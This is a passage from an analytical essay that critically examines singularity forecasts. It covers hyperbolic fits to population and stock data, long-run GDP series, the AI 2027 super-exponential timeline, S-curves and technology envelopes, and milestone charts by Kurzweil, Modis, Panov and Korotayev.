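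The last column, which is more informative than the average, shows that the predicted date moved back by 28 years over thirty years, so the singularity stayed about 60 years away. If the formula were right, the date should have become more precise and drawn closer as new data came in. The 28-year shift is what one would expect if growth had stopped accelerating, as population growth did after 1970.

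For the Dow, they used a still more flexible formula and rejected most of the fits because their parameters fell outside a range based partly on earlier work on crashes. The remaining five gave dates of 2053, 2046, 2067, 2009 and 2007. They preferred the 2053 fit because it had the smallest error and what they considered the most reasonable parameters. But its error was only about one part in ten thousand smaller than that of the 2046 fit. The agreement with the population date of 2056 depends a good deal on which fit they chose.

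The fit also predicted that the Dow would reach 36,000 to 40,000 by 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026. The first prediction was fairly accurate, as the index closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024. But the index was still far below 100,000 in 2026.

Grobys (2023), in *A finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the US equity market*, applied the same type of formula to the S&P 500 from 1871 to 2022 and got a date of June 2050, with a 95 per cent interval from December 2043 to December 2050. The date didn't move later when another twenty years of data were added, which is some support for it. But most of the data cover the same American stock market in the same years as the earlier estimate. Grobys also warns that estimating all the parameters at once "will inevitably generate spurious fits", and so fixes some of them at first, which makes the narrow interval hard to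 take at face value.

### Output estimated from population

The data create another problem for the agreement between population and world output. Johansen and Sornette used De Long's estimates of world output. De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C*, multiplies population by average income per person. Economists had estimates of average income back to 1820, but for earlier years De Long estimated it from population growth.

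He had noticed that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, population grew faster when incomes were higher. An extra percentage point of yearly population growth went with an extra $1,165 of income per person. He assumed that the same relation held in earlier times, calculated income per person from population growth, and multiplied by population to get total income. In the version that Equitable Growth reprinted, he admits that, "lacking data, we can make data up out of thin air" from the low growth rates before 1500.

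For about 1,800 of the 2,000 years that Johansen and Sornette studied, the output figures are population figures in another form. De Long's estimate of world output grows 3.2-fold between the years 1 and 1500, and population alone accounts for a factor of 2.5. If the population estimates for those centuries are wrong, the output estimates will be wrong too, usually in the same direction.

De Long's preferred series also multiplies output per person by an extra factor of four between 1800 and the present to allow for new kinds of goods. He calls the size of this adjustment somewhat arbitrary. World output grows 234-fold from 1800 to 2000 with the adjustment and 59-fold without it. Hanson (2000) used the preferred series and presumably gave Johansen and Sornette the same one. If so, part of the acceleration they found comes from De Long's allowance for new goods.

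Using another source wouldn't help much. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) considers two candidate series for long-run world growth, De Long's and one begun by the economic historian Angus Maddison. Maddison relied heavily on Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 population atlas for the years before 1500. De Long took his population figures from the economist Michael Kremer, and they come largely from the same atlas. De Long remarks that the close agreement between long-run population estimates doesn't make them correct.

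It is also odd that Johansen and Sornette fitted the hyperbola to population itself but to the logarithm of output, which implies that output would rise enormously faster than population near the critical date. One reason they gave for taking logarithms was inflation, which makes sense for a stock index but not for De Long's figures, which were already in constant 1990 dollars.

### A shared date and a change of regime

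Johansen and Sornette expected the dates to agree, and gave a model to explain why. In a simplified version with a fixed population, the growth of technology and the growth of capital each depend on the existing levels of both. Technology might not grow hyperbolically by itself, because each discovery helps too little with the next. But if capital speeds up discovery and discovery speeds up the growth of capital, the two together can reach infinity even when neither could alone. They must then reach it on the same date, since each depends on the other.

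The mathematics is correct, and it would be odd if population and the economy had unrelated critical dates. The model makes a common date likely, but it doesn't imply that the date is 2052. Estimating a date for each series separately and comparing them would have been a good test. However, there is no separate estimate for output, and the estimates for the other series that left the date free were too imprecise to show whether the dates match.

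Their other reply concerns the slowdown in population growth, which by 2001 was well known and had lasted thirty years. They argued that a real system never reaches infinity, because friction and its limited size round off the curve shortly before the critical point. A coin spinning on a table, for example, wobbles faster and faster and then stops. The slowdown began about 80 years before 2052, a gap of about 4 per cent of the period they studied, so they took it as a sign that the world was already entering the transition.

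This is reasonable as physics, but both continued acceleration and a slowdown now fit the theory, so it is hard to say what population trend would have counted against it. The new regime is also very loosely defined. It could be a severe recession, a balanced society based on knowledge, or a new burst of growth after people colonise other planets. If population had followed an S-curve, growth would have slowed in much the same way, with no special event in 2052. Hüsler and Sornette (2014), in *Human population and atmospheric carbon dioxide growth dynamics*, later found that population growth had accelerated until the mid-1960s, then slowed, and had recently settled near steady exponential growth of 1 per cent a year.

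### Roodman's random shocks

Hyperbolic growth is more plausible for world output than for population, since richer people can have fewer children and still produce more. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, models output in a way that avoids several of the weaknesses above. His model lets the growth rate depend on the level of output and adds random shocks, so that an unusually good or bad century affects all later growth. He estimates the parameters from thousands of years of output data, without choosing an end date in advance. The model produces a range of possible futures with a probability for each.

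In almost all of them output becomes infinite, and the median year is 2047. Roodman calls this implausible, but doesn't think that is enough to reject the model. If he allows the economy to use up natural resources, the infinities disappear, and an explosion can lead to a collapse. He concludes that the world economy tends towards instability over the long run, and that the steady growth of the last century or so may be misleading. Roodman (2026), a later version of the paper, keeps 2047 as the median.

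Roodman reports that most of the historical observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. This fit is too close, because only a fifth of the observations would fall in that band if the model had the right amount of randomness. The recorded history is smoother than the model predicts, possibly because economists built the early part of it from a few population estimates and smooth assumptions about income.

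Roodman also acknowledges that the model has trouble with the stable growth of recent decades, the period that matters most for a date as close as 2047. If output followed a simple hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2047, it would be growing by about 5 per cent a year now and by 10 per cent in 2037. World output is growing by about 3 per cent. This doesn't refute Roodman, because the random shocks in his model allow growth to lag for a while and catch up later, but the catching up would have to start soon.

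Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, gives a good explanation of why the acceleration stopped. For most of the last ten thousand years, extra output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and the ideas raised output. Once families began having fewer children as they became richer, extra output no longer led to more people. Since then, income per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for about 150 years. On this account, the old hyperbola can't be extended because one of its causes has gone. The acceleration could return if AI systems can do the work of people, since a richer economy could then build more workers. But that depends on what AI can do, and we can't work out when it would happen from the economic history of the last ten thousand years.

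### Nordhaus's warning signs

The economist William Nordhaus asked what the economy should look like if it were already on the way to a singularity, instead of extending a curve. He published *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* as a working paper in 2015 and in its final form as Nordhaus (2021).

His model depends mainly on how easily information and computing can replace ordinary inputs such as labour. If the replacement is easy, businesses use more computing as it gets cheaper, it accounts for a growing share of the economy, and its rapid improvement speeds up overall growth. If the replacement is hard, businesses spend a shrinking share of their money on computing, and the slower-growing parts of the economy limit overall growth. A hospital with free computers, for example, still needs nurses. Fast growth in computing therefore isn't enough for a singularity, however long the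 trend lasts.

Under the model, productivity should grow faster and faster before a singularity, and capital's share of national income should rise towards 100 per cent because machines would be doing nearly all the work. The prices of capital goods should also fall at an increasing rate. Futurism reports that two of the working paper's seven indicators pointed towards a singularity. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary of the 2021 version on a discussion forum, counts six empirical tests and notes that productivity growth was slowing instead of speeding up. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, which the summary takes to mean not before 2100.

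These tests are more useful than another fitted date because they could have given the opposite result, and anyone can repeat them as new data arrive. They work best for a gradual acceleration such as a hyperbola describes, and would give much less warning if a new technology suddenly made it easy to replace labour. Nordhaus's data also predate the recent growth of AI. His result is good evidence that computing hadn't set off an economic singularity by about 2020, but weaker evidence about the rest of the century.

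### The super-exponential curve in AI 2027

A forecast of AI published in April 2025 used the same mathematics. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, came with a timeline model by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic. One version of the model extends METR's time horizon until it is long enough for an AI to replace the best programmers at an AI company. The forecasters gave substantial weight to a "super-exponential" curve, in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

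If the first doubling takes a time *T*, all the doublings together take

*T* × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10*T*

If the first doubling takes five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months. The curve follows von Foerster's formula, with an exponent of about 6.6 instead of 0.99.

A physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique in June 2025. He objected that the curve reaches infinity within a few years almost regardless of where it starts, that the evidence for it was thin, and that it didn't match METR's earlier data when extended backwards. The first objection can be checked by again using a month of work as the target. The super-exponential curve takes 27 months to get there from a horizon of one hour, and 38 months from a horizon of one minute. A sixtyfold difference in the starting horizon therefore changes the forecast by less than a year, whereas with steady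 five-month doublings it would change it by about two and a half years. The date depends mostly on the assumption that each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last, and the forecasters had chosen that number by judgement.

Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the published explanation, but defended the curve. An AI that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. If such an AI is ever to exist, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. He and his colleagues also thought that later doublings should be easier, because someone who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one.

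The first argument is sound, but it doesn't establish that the acceleration has begun or how strong it is. The second is plausible, though a longer project also gives an AI more chances to make a mistake it can't recover from. METR's newer measurements show faster growth, with doubling times well below the original seven months. So far, though, a single change from a slower exponential to a faster one would explain these measurements about as well as a curve that keeps getting steeper.

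In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model with one that put the full automation of coding several years later. The group said this was mainly because it now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The new model still allows each doubling of the horizon to be easier than the last, and how much easier remains a matter of judgement.

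## S-curves and the claim that a new technology always takes over

The exponential and the hyperbola both grow without limit, which nothing real can do for long. The simplest curve that levels off is the logistic, or S-curve. It assumes that growth is proportional both to the amount already reached and to the room that is left, so growth is slow at the start, fastest in the middle and slow again at the end. The formula is

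*X*(*t*) = *M* / (1 + e^(−*a*(*t* − *t*₀)))

where *M* is the ceiling, *t*₀ is the date when the curve is halfway there, and *a* sets the steepness. Long before *t*₀, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the curve is almost exactly the exponential *M*e^(*a*(*t* − *t*₀)).

### Why early data don't show the ceiling

When an S-curve has reached a fraction *p* of its ceiling, the exponential that matches its early growth is too high by a fraction *p*/(1 − *p*) of the curve's actual value. The table applies this to a quantity that doubles every two years at first.

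| Share of ceiling reached | Exponential too high by | Years until halfway |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 13 |
| 5% | 5% | 8 |
| 10% | 11% | 6 |
| 25% | 33% | 3 |
| 50% | 100% | 0 |

Few measurements of technology are accurate to 1 per cent. Even the 11 per cent gap is easy to miss, because Farmer and Lafond found that a typical yearly shock to the cost of transistors was about twice that size. But the curves soon separate. A forecaster who starts at 1 per cent of the ceiling and extends the exponential for thirty years will predict a 33,000-fold increase, when the real increase is just under a hundredfold.

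Modis thinks nobody can mistake an S-curve for an exponential once it passes 13 per cent of its ceiling. His own example of US oil suggests it takes longer to tell them apart, because an exponential fitted cumulative production well until 1951, when by his estimate production had reached about 20 per cent of its ceiling.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that sometimes even perfect data can't reveal where growth will level off. The logistic formula assumes that the ceiling slows growth slightly from the beginning. A real process might instead grow exponentially until it is halfway to its ceiling, and only then slow down. Until that point the curve would look the same whatever its ceiling, so no number of exact measurements could reveal where the ceiling is. A logistic fitted to those measurements would still give a ceiling, but it would come from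 the formula and not from the data.

Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic and fitted logistic curves as the cases came in. The fits kept placing the turning point close to the date of the forecast until the real one arrived. Real forecasters have made the same mistake. A July 2020 paper predicted that Covid-19 would peak that October and infect 14 million people in total. A year later, the true number was already at least ten times as high.

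Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, measured these errors with about 35,000 fits to simulated data. If the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to within 10 per cent, the estimated ceiling should be within 20 per cent of the true one, with 90 per cent confidence. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, gives the confidence as 95 per cent. This accuracy is good, but it requires data up to at least the halfway point, where the percentage growth rate has already fallen by half.

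When the data cover less of the curve, they barely constrain the ceiling. Modis fitted world population from the time of Christ to 2000 and got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, give or take 75 per cent. He describes this curve as 23 per cent complete, but the six billion people alive in 2000 are a third of 1 per cent of 1.75 trillion. His fit to the twentieth century alone levels off at about 9 billion, so his two ceilings differ by a factor of nearly 200.

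### The defence from successors

Vinge, Broderick and Kurzweil all accept that individual technologies level off, but they argue that another one then takes over. Vinge told his San Diego audience that successful technologies "are usually a superposition of saturating curves", and Broderick explained that as one curve falls away, another makes up for it. Together these curves trace an envelope curve, which on this view can keep rising after each of its component curves has stopped.

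Kurzweil gave the fullest version of this argument in a reply published with Modis's chapter. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes through the 1950s until they could get no further, then transistors replaced the tubes, and integrated circuits replaced separate transistors. Kurzweil claims that exponential growth lasts for the basic measures of information technology, such as calculations per second per dollar, because they aren't tied to one way of building a machine. He doesn't claim that every exponential lasts. Modis's examples of levelling off included car accidents, AIDS deaths and the number of Internet users, and Kurzweil is right that none of these is a basic measure of information technology.

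His defence works only if forecasters can tell in advance what counts as an information technology. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes a claim that nearly all of medicine has become an information technology and will therefore improve exponentially. It also quotes *The Second Machine Age* (2014), which explains that batteries haven't improved exponentially because they are chemical devices. Yet the price of lithium-ion batteries has fallen by about 90 per cent since 2010. If writers can add fields to the category when they expect growth and leave out fields that have disappointed them, the category won't help predict which envelope will keep rising.

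### Computers and particle accelerators

Computing fits the defence very well. *What Next?*, a 1999 lecture by the computer scientist Jim Gray, describes three periods of growth in performance per dollar. It doubled every seven years from 1890 to 1960, before transistors took over, every 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985 with separate electronic parts, and every year after 1985 with chips that held very large numbers of transistors. Each new technology improved faster than the last. Gray measured performance as operations per second times the number of bits in each operation, so a machine doesn't score higher by doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long. Few later charts make this adjustment, although AI chips have gained much of their speed from using shorter numbers.

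Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested six long records of data storage, bandwidth and computing speed, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. They could reject steady exponential growth in all six because the doubling times had been getting shorter. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) reviews a wider range of technologies and finds steady exponential improvement. Both papers find that S-curves seen in short stretches of data don't hold up in the long run. In optical lithography, which prints circuits on chips, improvement once flattened only temporarily.

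Particle accelerators followed the same pattern for a generation. Ernest Lawrence's first cyclotron gave particles an energy of 80,000 electronvolts in 1931, and a synchrotron at Brookhaven reached 33 billion in 1960, so the energy doubled about every 19 months. Stanley Livingston, who had built the cyclotron with Lawrence, drew the envelope over the energies of successive kinds of machine, each of which had levelled off.

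A forecaster who extended that envelope from 1960 for thirty years would have predicted beams of about 20,000 trillion electronvolts by 1990. The best machine that year, the Tevatron, reached 0.9 trillion. Beam energy understates the progress somewhat, because the Tevatron collided two beams head-on, which makes better use of the energy. The Large Hadron Collider reached 6.8 trillion per beam in 2022, less than three doublings in 32 years.

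Accelerators stalled even though physicists had designed a successor, the Superconducting Super Collider, with 20 trillion electronvolts per beam. The US Congress cancelled it in 1993 as its cost rose, after workers had dug part of the tunnel. Vehicle speed has levelled off too, although engineers know how to build faster rockets.

*On Phenomenology of Complex Scientific Systems* (2011) suggests that such envelopes look exponential because the builders of each new machine aim for a certain multiple of what the last one achieved. Each step therefore multiplies the total, which produces a straight line on a semi-logarithmic graph. The line continues only if someone pays for each new step on time.

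### Modis's lulls

Modis has a stronger objection than his examples of levelling off. He accepts that S-curves follow one another, but argues that slow periods separate them and that their envelope is itself an S-curve with a ceiling. He expects the slow periods to last about as long as the fast ones, so he predicted a decade of slow growth in Internet use, and a lull of about twenty years in microchips and PC operating systems, ending around 2030.

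The Internet kept growing quickly, with the number of users roughly tripling between 2005 and 2015. Modis put the American ceiling at 72 per cent of the population, but more than 90 per cent of Americans are now online. His evidence for operating systems was the time between releases of Microsoft Windows. He took Windows XP, which had lasted longest, as the middle of the envelope and expected the gaps to keep shrinking. But Windows 10 went more than six years without a successor, longer than XP.

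US oil production supports him better. Yearly output peaked in 1970, fell for most of the next four decades, and passed its old record in 2018 after drillers learned to extract oil from shale. Someone who had expected a successor technology would have been right, but decades too early. Computing had no such gap. Gray's first two periods overlap by five years because transistors were improving before the older machines had gone out of use.

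Modis can't appeal to a natural law to show that computing must soon behave like oil. He says himself that the logistic applies to something that multiplies and competes for a limited niche, and it isn't clear what the niche for computation is or how large it is. He also accepts a good fit as evidence that the law applies, which is risky because the logistic fits so many things. Modis recalls the forecaster Cesare Marchetti telling him that "anything that begins and ends an existence will fit a logistic".

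### A ceiling measured from the knee

In 2006 Modis estimated how much growth an apparently exponential trend has left. For three cases, he compared the level at the "knee", where growth seems to take off, with the ceiling. The knee was at about 3 per cent of the ceiling for Moore's law, 10 per cent for US oil, and 8 or 28 per cent for world population, depending on when the population explosion is said to begin. He concluded that a trend at its knee will grow by a factor of less than 100 before it stops.

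But an exponential has no knee, as he argued earlier in the same article, so his factor depends on where the observer places one. Someone who dated the population explosion from the first cities, when there were perhaps 10 million people, would get a factor of 900 from the same curve and ceiling.

Modis later lowered the estimate in *There Will Be No Singularity*, putting the remaining growth at a factor of 7 to 10, partly because he thinks a process that has achieved less than a tenth of its growth can't affect society much. He compares such a process to a seedling that a rabbit can eat. But the effect of computers depends on how much they can do, not on what share that is of some unknown maximum.

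If the knee was near in 2005, as Kurzweil wrote that year, supercomputers have already broken the rule. The fastest machine at the end of 2005, BlueGene/L, did 2.8 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second. The Chinese system LineShine does 2.2 × 10¹⁸, according to IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world’s most powerful supercomputer* (2026), which is nearly 8,000 times as many. In 2012 Modis estimated that the number of transistors on a chip would increase at most eightfold, from about 3 billion on Intel's largest processor that year. By 2022 Nvidia was selling a chip with 80 billion, more than three times his limit, although it was larger and of a different kind.

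Modis got a much higher limit for supercomputers by placing the knee in 2045. He took Kurzweil's forecast for that year, 6 × 10²³ calculations per second, allowed for less than a further hundredfold increase, and put the ultimate limit below 10²⁵. (A full hundredfold increase would give 6 × 10²⁵.) LineShine would have to be 4.5 million times as fast to reach 10²⁵. At LineShine's present efficiency, a machine that fast would use roughly ten times as much power as humanity uses now.

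Even if this limit is right, it hardly affects the date of a singularity. By Kurzweil's estimate, a machine at 10²⁵ would have the computing power of a billion human brains, so the curve would pass any plausible threshold long before it flattened. Modis's limit contradicts Kurzweil's forecast of 10⁵⁰ for the more distant future, but not his forecast for 2045, because Modis calculated the limit using Kurzweil's curve up to that year. Modis says he doubts that the trend will last that long.

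### What keeps the computing envelope rising

An envelope can rise because the technology gets better or because people put more resources into it. BlueGene/L drew about 1.4 megawatts, while LineShine draws 42. Of the 13 doublings in speed between them, five came from using more electricity.

Research effort has grown too. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculate that doubling the density of a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports the same finding as a yearly fall of 6.8 per cent in each researcher's contribution to the growth of chip density. Moore's law held because companies hired enough researchers to make up for this fall.

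If the decline continues at that rate, sustaining Moore's law for another thirty years will require nearly eight times as many researchers as today. AI systems could do some of their work. But a forecast is circular if it relies on AI systems to extend the hardware trend and uses that trend to predict when capable AI will arrive.

Even with all this effort, chip density has fallen behind the pace of doubling every two years. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, says that its main process of 2023 fits about 1.3 times as many transistors into a typical chip of a given size as its process of 2020. For the process that entered mass production at the end of 2025, it claims a further increase of only about 15 per cent. The combined gain is about 50 per cent in more than five years, whereas doubling every two years would have produced a more than sixfold increase. Manufacturers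 now add transistors largely by making chips bigger, joining several together and stacking memory in layers. In 2005 Kurzweil predicted that three-dimensional circuits would be the next technology to take over. The stacking partly supports his prediction, although heat is hard to remove from stacked processors.

Improvement in the fastest supercomputers has slowed as well. The record speed doubled about every 13 months between 1993 and 2011, and has doubled about every 23 months since. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the combined speed of the 500 fastest was only 4.4 per cent higher than six months earlier, and that the list had fewer new machines than ever before.

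But the main reason is that the chips are going to AI data centres instead. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year. The largest known AI data centres together hold the equivalent of 15.8 million Nvidia H100 chips. Growth in computing therefore appears to have stalled when measured by the supercomputer list, but to be faster than ever when measured by AI chips.

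Better chips account for only part of the 2.5-fold growth. Epoch estimated in 2022 that graphics chips' computing power per dollar was rising by about a third each year. If that is still roughly true, spending on AI chips has to nearly double every year to supply the rest. That spending is already several hundred billion dollars a year, and at that pace it would exceed the output of the whole world economy within about a decade. AI computing therefore can't keep growing at its present rate for thirty years, however good the successor technologies are.

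### Extending an envelope for thirty years

A thirty-year forecast with a two-year doubling time assumes a further 33,000-fold improvement. The past record in computing is some evidence for this, since new technologies have arrived in time to continue the trend for over a century. But Nagy and colleagues were cautious about their own record and, given the acceleration, questioned whether past trends could be sustained.

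The measure has to mean the same thing throughout, as Gray's did. There also has to be enough room to improve before reaching physical limits. Kurzweil calculates that physics allows computing per dollar to improve another trillionfold or more. He may be right, but physics also allows a spacecraft to fly thousands of times faster than Apollo 10, so a forecaster also needs at least one definite successor technology and some evidence that people can build it at an acceptable price. Engineers can point to several designs already in development for the next ten years of computing, but the forecast for the twenty years after that depends on technologies that nobody has yet chosen.

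Better software could make up for slower hardware. In his reply to Modis, Kurzweil cites a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and about a minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. But this is one problem, and a forecaster would need a long record across many problems before adding such gains to the envelope.

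The forecaster also has to allow for the next technology arriving late, because each year without growth delays the crossing date by a year. Particle physicists, for example, have already waited more than thirty years since Congress cancelled their next accelerator.

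## Milestone charts and the choice of events

People can measure population, output and computing speed, at least roughly. Some forecasters instead use the dates of major events, such as the origin of life, the invention of writing and the spread of the Internet. They first have to choose which events to count, and can then calculate when the intervals between them will reach zero if they keep shrinking.

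### Adams's law of squares

The American historian Henry Adams probably made the earliest calculation of this kind in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History". He dated the essay 1 January 1909, and it appeared after his death in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919). Adams divided history into phases according to how people thought. A religious phase gave way in 1600 to a mechanical phase, the age of Galileo and Descartes, which lasted until 1900. An electric phase would follow, and then an "ethereal" phase that would bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities".

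To date the phases, Adams borrowed a law of squares from electricity and made the length of each phase, in years, the square root of the length of the one before. The mechanical phase had lasted 300 years, so the religious phase must have lasted 300², or 90,000 years. The electric phase would last √300, or about 17 years, and end in 1917. The ethereal phase would last about four years and end in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted another hundred years, the ethereal phase would end in about 2025.

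The sums are right, but the square root of a length of time depends on the unit, and Adams counted in years. The table shows the result for the same 300-year phase in other units.

| Unit | Religious phase | Electric phase | Ethereal phase | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 1.1 million years | 5 years | 8 months | 1905 |
| Years | 90,000 years | 17 years | 4 years | 1921 |
| Decades | 9,000 years | 55 years | 23 years | 1978 |
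| Centuries | 900 years | 173 years | 132 years | 2205 |

The rule doesn't produce a final date either. Taking successive square roots from four years gives phases of 2, 1.4 and 1.2 years, and the phases continue forever, approaching one year each. Adams got a final date only because he stopped at the ethereal phase. He also thought a physicist might date the end of the mechanical phase to about 1870, when the dynamo arrived, which would mean that thought had reached its limit in 1890, well before he wrote the essay.

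Adams didn't claim much for the calculation. He called it an ideal case and left the real formula to physicists.

### A straight line through four billion years

The best-known modern version is a chart in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. It plots the time since each event on the horizontal axis and the time from that event to the next on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line that runs from gaps of billions of years down to gaps of decades. The table gives some of the dates behind the chart, in years before 2000, from the list Modis compiled.

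| Event | Years ago | Years to the next event | Gap as a share of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 4 billion | 1.9 billion | 48% |
| Cambrian explosion of animal life | 430 million | 220 million | 51% |
| Chimpanzees and humans diverge | 5.1 million | 2.9 million | 57% |
| First cities | 11,000 | 6,100 | 55% |
| Renaissance and printing | 539 | 316 | 59% |
| Radio, aeroplane, modern physics | 100 | 50 | 50% |

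Each event comes roughly halfway between the previous one and the present. The last column gives each gap as a share of the earlier event's age, and in 22 of the 27 gaps that share is between 40 and 70 per cent. When the share is constant, the points form a straight line on this kind of chart, which readers take as a sign of steady acceleration. If the pattern continued exactly, more and more events would fall just before a certain date, as with the hyperbolic curves described earlier.

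That date is the zero of the horizontal scale, just the year from which the compiler counted back. Kurzweil uses the chart to argue that the acceleration in computing continues a very old and general pattern, not to derive his date of 2045.

### Where the dates came from

Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, gathered thirteen lists of turning points in the history of the universe, life and humanity. He combined their 302 entries in a histogram and took 28 "canonical" milestones from its peaks. The averaging distorted some dates. For example, it placed the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs 55 million years ago, which is about 11 million years too recent.

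He then measured the change each milestone introduced. He defined a milestone's importance as this change multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and assumed that all 28 were equally important. The change is then inversely proportional to the time until the next milestone. The assumption of equal importance puts flowering plants on a par with the Industrial Revolution, and all his later results depend on it.

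Kurzweil plotted fifteen lists as independent sources. The more lists agree, the less the pattern can depend on one person's choice of events. Modis, who had supplied nearly all of the data, objected to this count in his 2006 review, *The Singularity Myth*. Two of the lists weren't independent. One had come to him without dates, so he added them himself, and the other consisted of his own guesses. He had the remaining twelve lists in front of him both times and considered the two heavily biased by them. The fifteenth list was an average of thirteen of the others, and Modis had published that average in a later article.

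That leaves at most twelve independent lists, and some of those were weak. One was an assignment that a biology professor posted online for a class. Only one list, the astronomer Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar", covered the whole period with dates. Most of the others each covered only the period its author specialized in, so the full line combines lists by people with different ideas of what makes an event important.

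Modis's histogram was also biased towards a straight line. He used longer time buckets for earlier periods, so two Stone Age events 10,000 years apart could fall into one bucket, even though fifty years could be enough to separate two peaks in the twentieth century. This method tends to produce milestones that are closer together in recent times, even if the events themselves are not.

### Two lists with nearly the same date

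*The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev, 2018) makes the strongest case for a real pattern. Korotayev admits that when he first saw such lists, he had serious doubts and many complaints about the choice of events and their dates. He changed his mind after comparing Modis's list with one by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, who worked in Moscow without knowing of Modis. Panov listed twenty "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991.

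Korotayev converted each gap into a rate of change, one divided by the gap, and fitted a hyperbola to each list. He left the end date free, instead of fixing it at the year from which the compiler counted back. For the version of Modis's list that Kurzweil used, the best fit was

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − *t*)

For Panov's list, the constant was 1.886 and the end date 2027. Each curve accounted for 99.9 per cent of the variation. Panov and Modis shared no sources. Panov used 30 works, 27 of them in Russian or in Russian translation, while Modis used sources in English. Only one event, the origin of life, had the same name and date in both lists. Korotayev concluded that such different lists could hardly lead to nearly the same equation unless the acceleration followed a real law.

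The close fit is less impressive than it looks, because the ages cover nine powers of ten and no gap can be longer than the age of the event that begins it. With 27 dates placed at random on a logarithmic scale from ten billion years ago to five years ago, the same kind of fit would typically account for about 97 per cent of the variation. The real lists do better because their events are more evenly spaced on that scale. But Modis's buckets tend to produce even spacing, and so does the habit of choosing one great revolution for each era.

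The agreement on the date depends on very few events. Moving the end date by thirty years makes almost no difference to the fit for a gap that began a million years ago, so the last one or two gaps largely determine the date. Panov's last gap runs from 1950 to 1991. Under Korotayev's equation, this 41-year gap implies that 77 years (41 × 1.886) remained in 1950, so that gap alone gives an end date of 2027. If Panov had ended his list with an event in 2001 instead, the same calculation would give 2046. In Modis's list, the gap from 1900 to 1950 gives 2003 and the gap from 1950 to 1995 gives 2042, and the fitted date lies between them.

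The two lists agree on the date mainly because each has an event in 1950 and another in the first half of the 1990s. Their differences over apes and stone tools, which Korotayev emphasises as a sign that the lists are independent, hardly affect the date.

The predicted date also depends on the method. Panov had already calculated an end date of 2004 from his own list by assuming that each phase was shorter than the last by a constant factor of about 2.67. The Russian researcher Sergey Grinchenko got 1981 from another series. The historian Akop Nazaretyan nevertheless wrote that researchers working independently had reached a "nearly unanimous" result around the middle of the twenty-first century. Korotayev checked the three researchers Nazaretyan had in mind and found that one had calculated no date, Kurzweil had fitted no hyperbola, and Panov's date was 2004. Korotayev also remarked that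 Adams's alternative date of 2025 isn't far from his own, but Adams's date depends on counting in years, so the closeness can only be a coincidence.

Korotayev also argues for a real law on the grounds that his equation has the same form as von Foerster's for population, which also points to 2027. Alexey Fomin, whose work he cites, found that population grew by a factor of between 2.5 and 2.8 from one of Panov's revolutions to the next, while the gaps shrank by about the same factor. A larger population has more inventors, which could explain why each revolution came sooner. But if population follows a hyperbola towards 2027, it must grow by a constant factor between any events chosen so that their distance from 2027 shrinks by that factor. The match follows from the two fitted curves, so it isn't separate evidence that population growth caused the revolutions. The number of inventors also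 can't explain the part of the line before there were people.

Korotayev reads the end date, 2029, as the approximate time of a turning point after which technological change becomes slower, not as the date of an explosion of technology. He thinks change has already begun to slow, as population growth did.

### How memory could draw the line

A compiler who knows the recent past in finer detail than the distant past could produce the whole pattern. Suppose that important events have always happened once every ten years, so that there have been 1,024 of them in the past 10,240 years. Someone in the year 2000 lists only 11: the events of 10,240 years ago, 5,120 years ago, 2,560 years ago and so on, down to 20 and 10 years ago. Each gap between listed events is half the age of the earlier event, so the gaps plotted against age form a straight line, and the hyperbola through the points reaches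 infinity in 2000.

A compiler with the same habits in 1500 would get the same line, except that it would reach infinity in 1500. Change didn't accelerate in this example, so the line's shape comes from how the compilers chose events, and its end date only from when they were working.

Korotayev's dates are nearly thirty years after 2000, but a small change to the example accounts for that. Suppose one important event happens every year, and an event *a* years old has a chance of 2/(*a* + 28) of getting onto the list. Events from the last few decades then have fairly similar chances, while the chances of much older events are roughly inversely proportional to their age. A list made in 2000 will contain, on average, 2/(2028 − *t*) events from each year *t*, which is almost exactly Korotayev's formula. By the same rule, a list made in 1900 would give a date of 1928.

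Two people with no sources in common can still have this same bias, because they look back from the same point in time. Modis and Panov first presented their results in 2002 and 2003.

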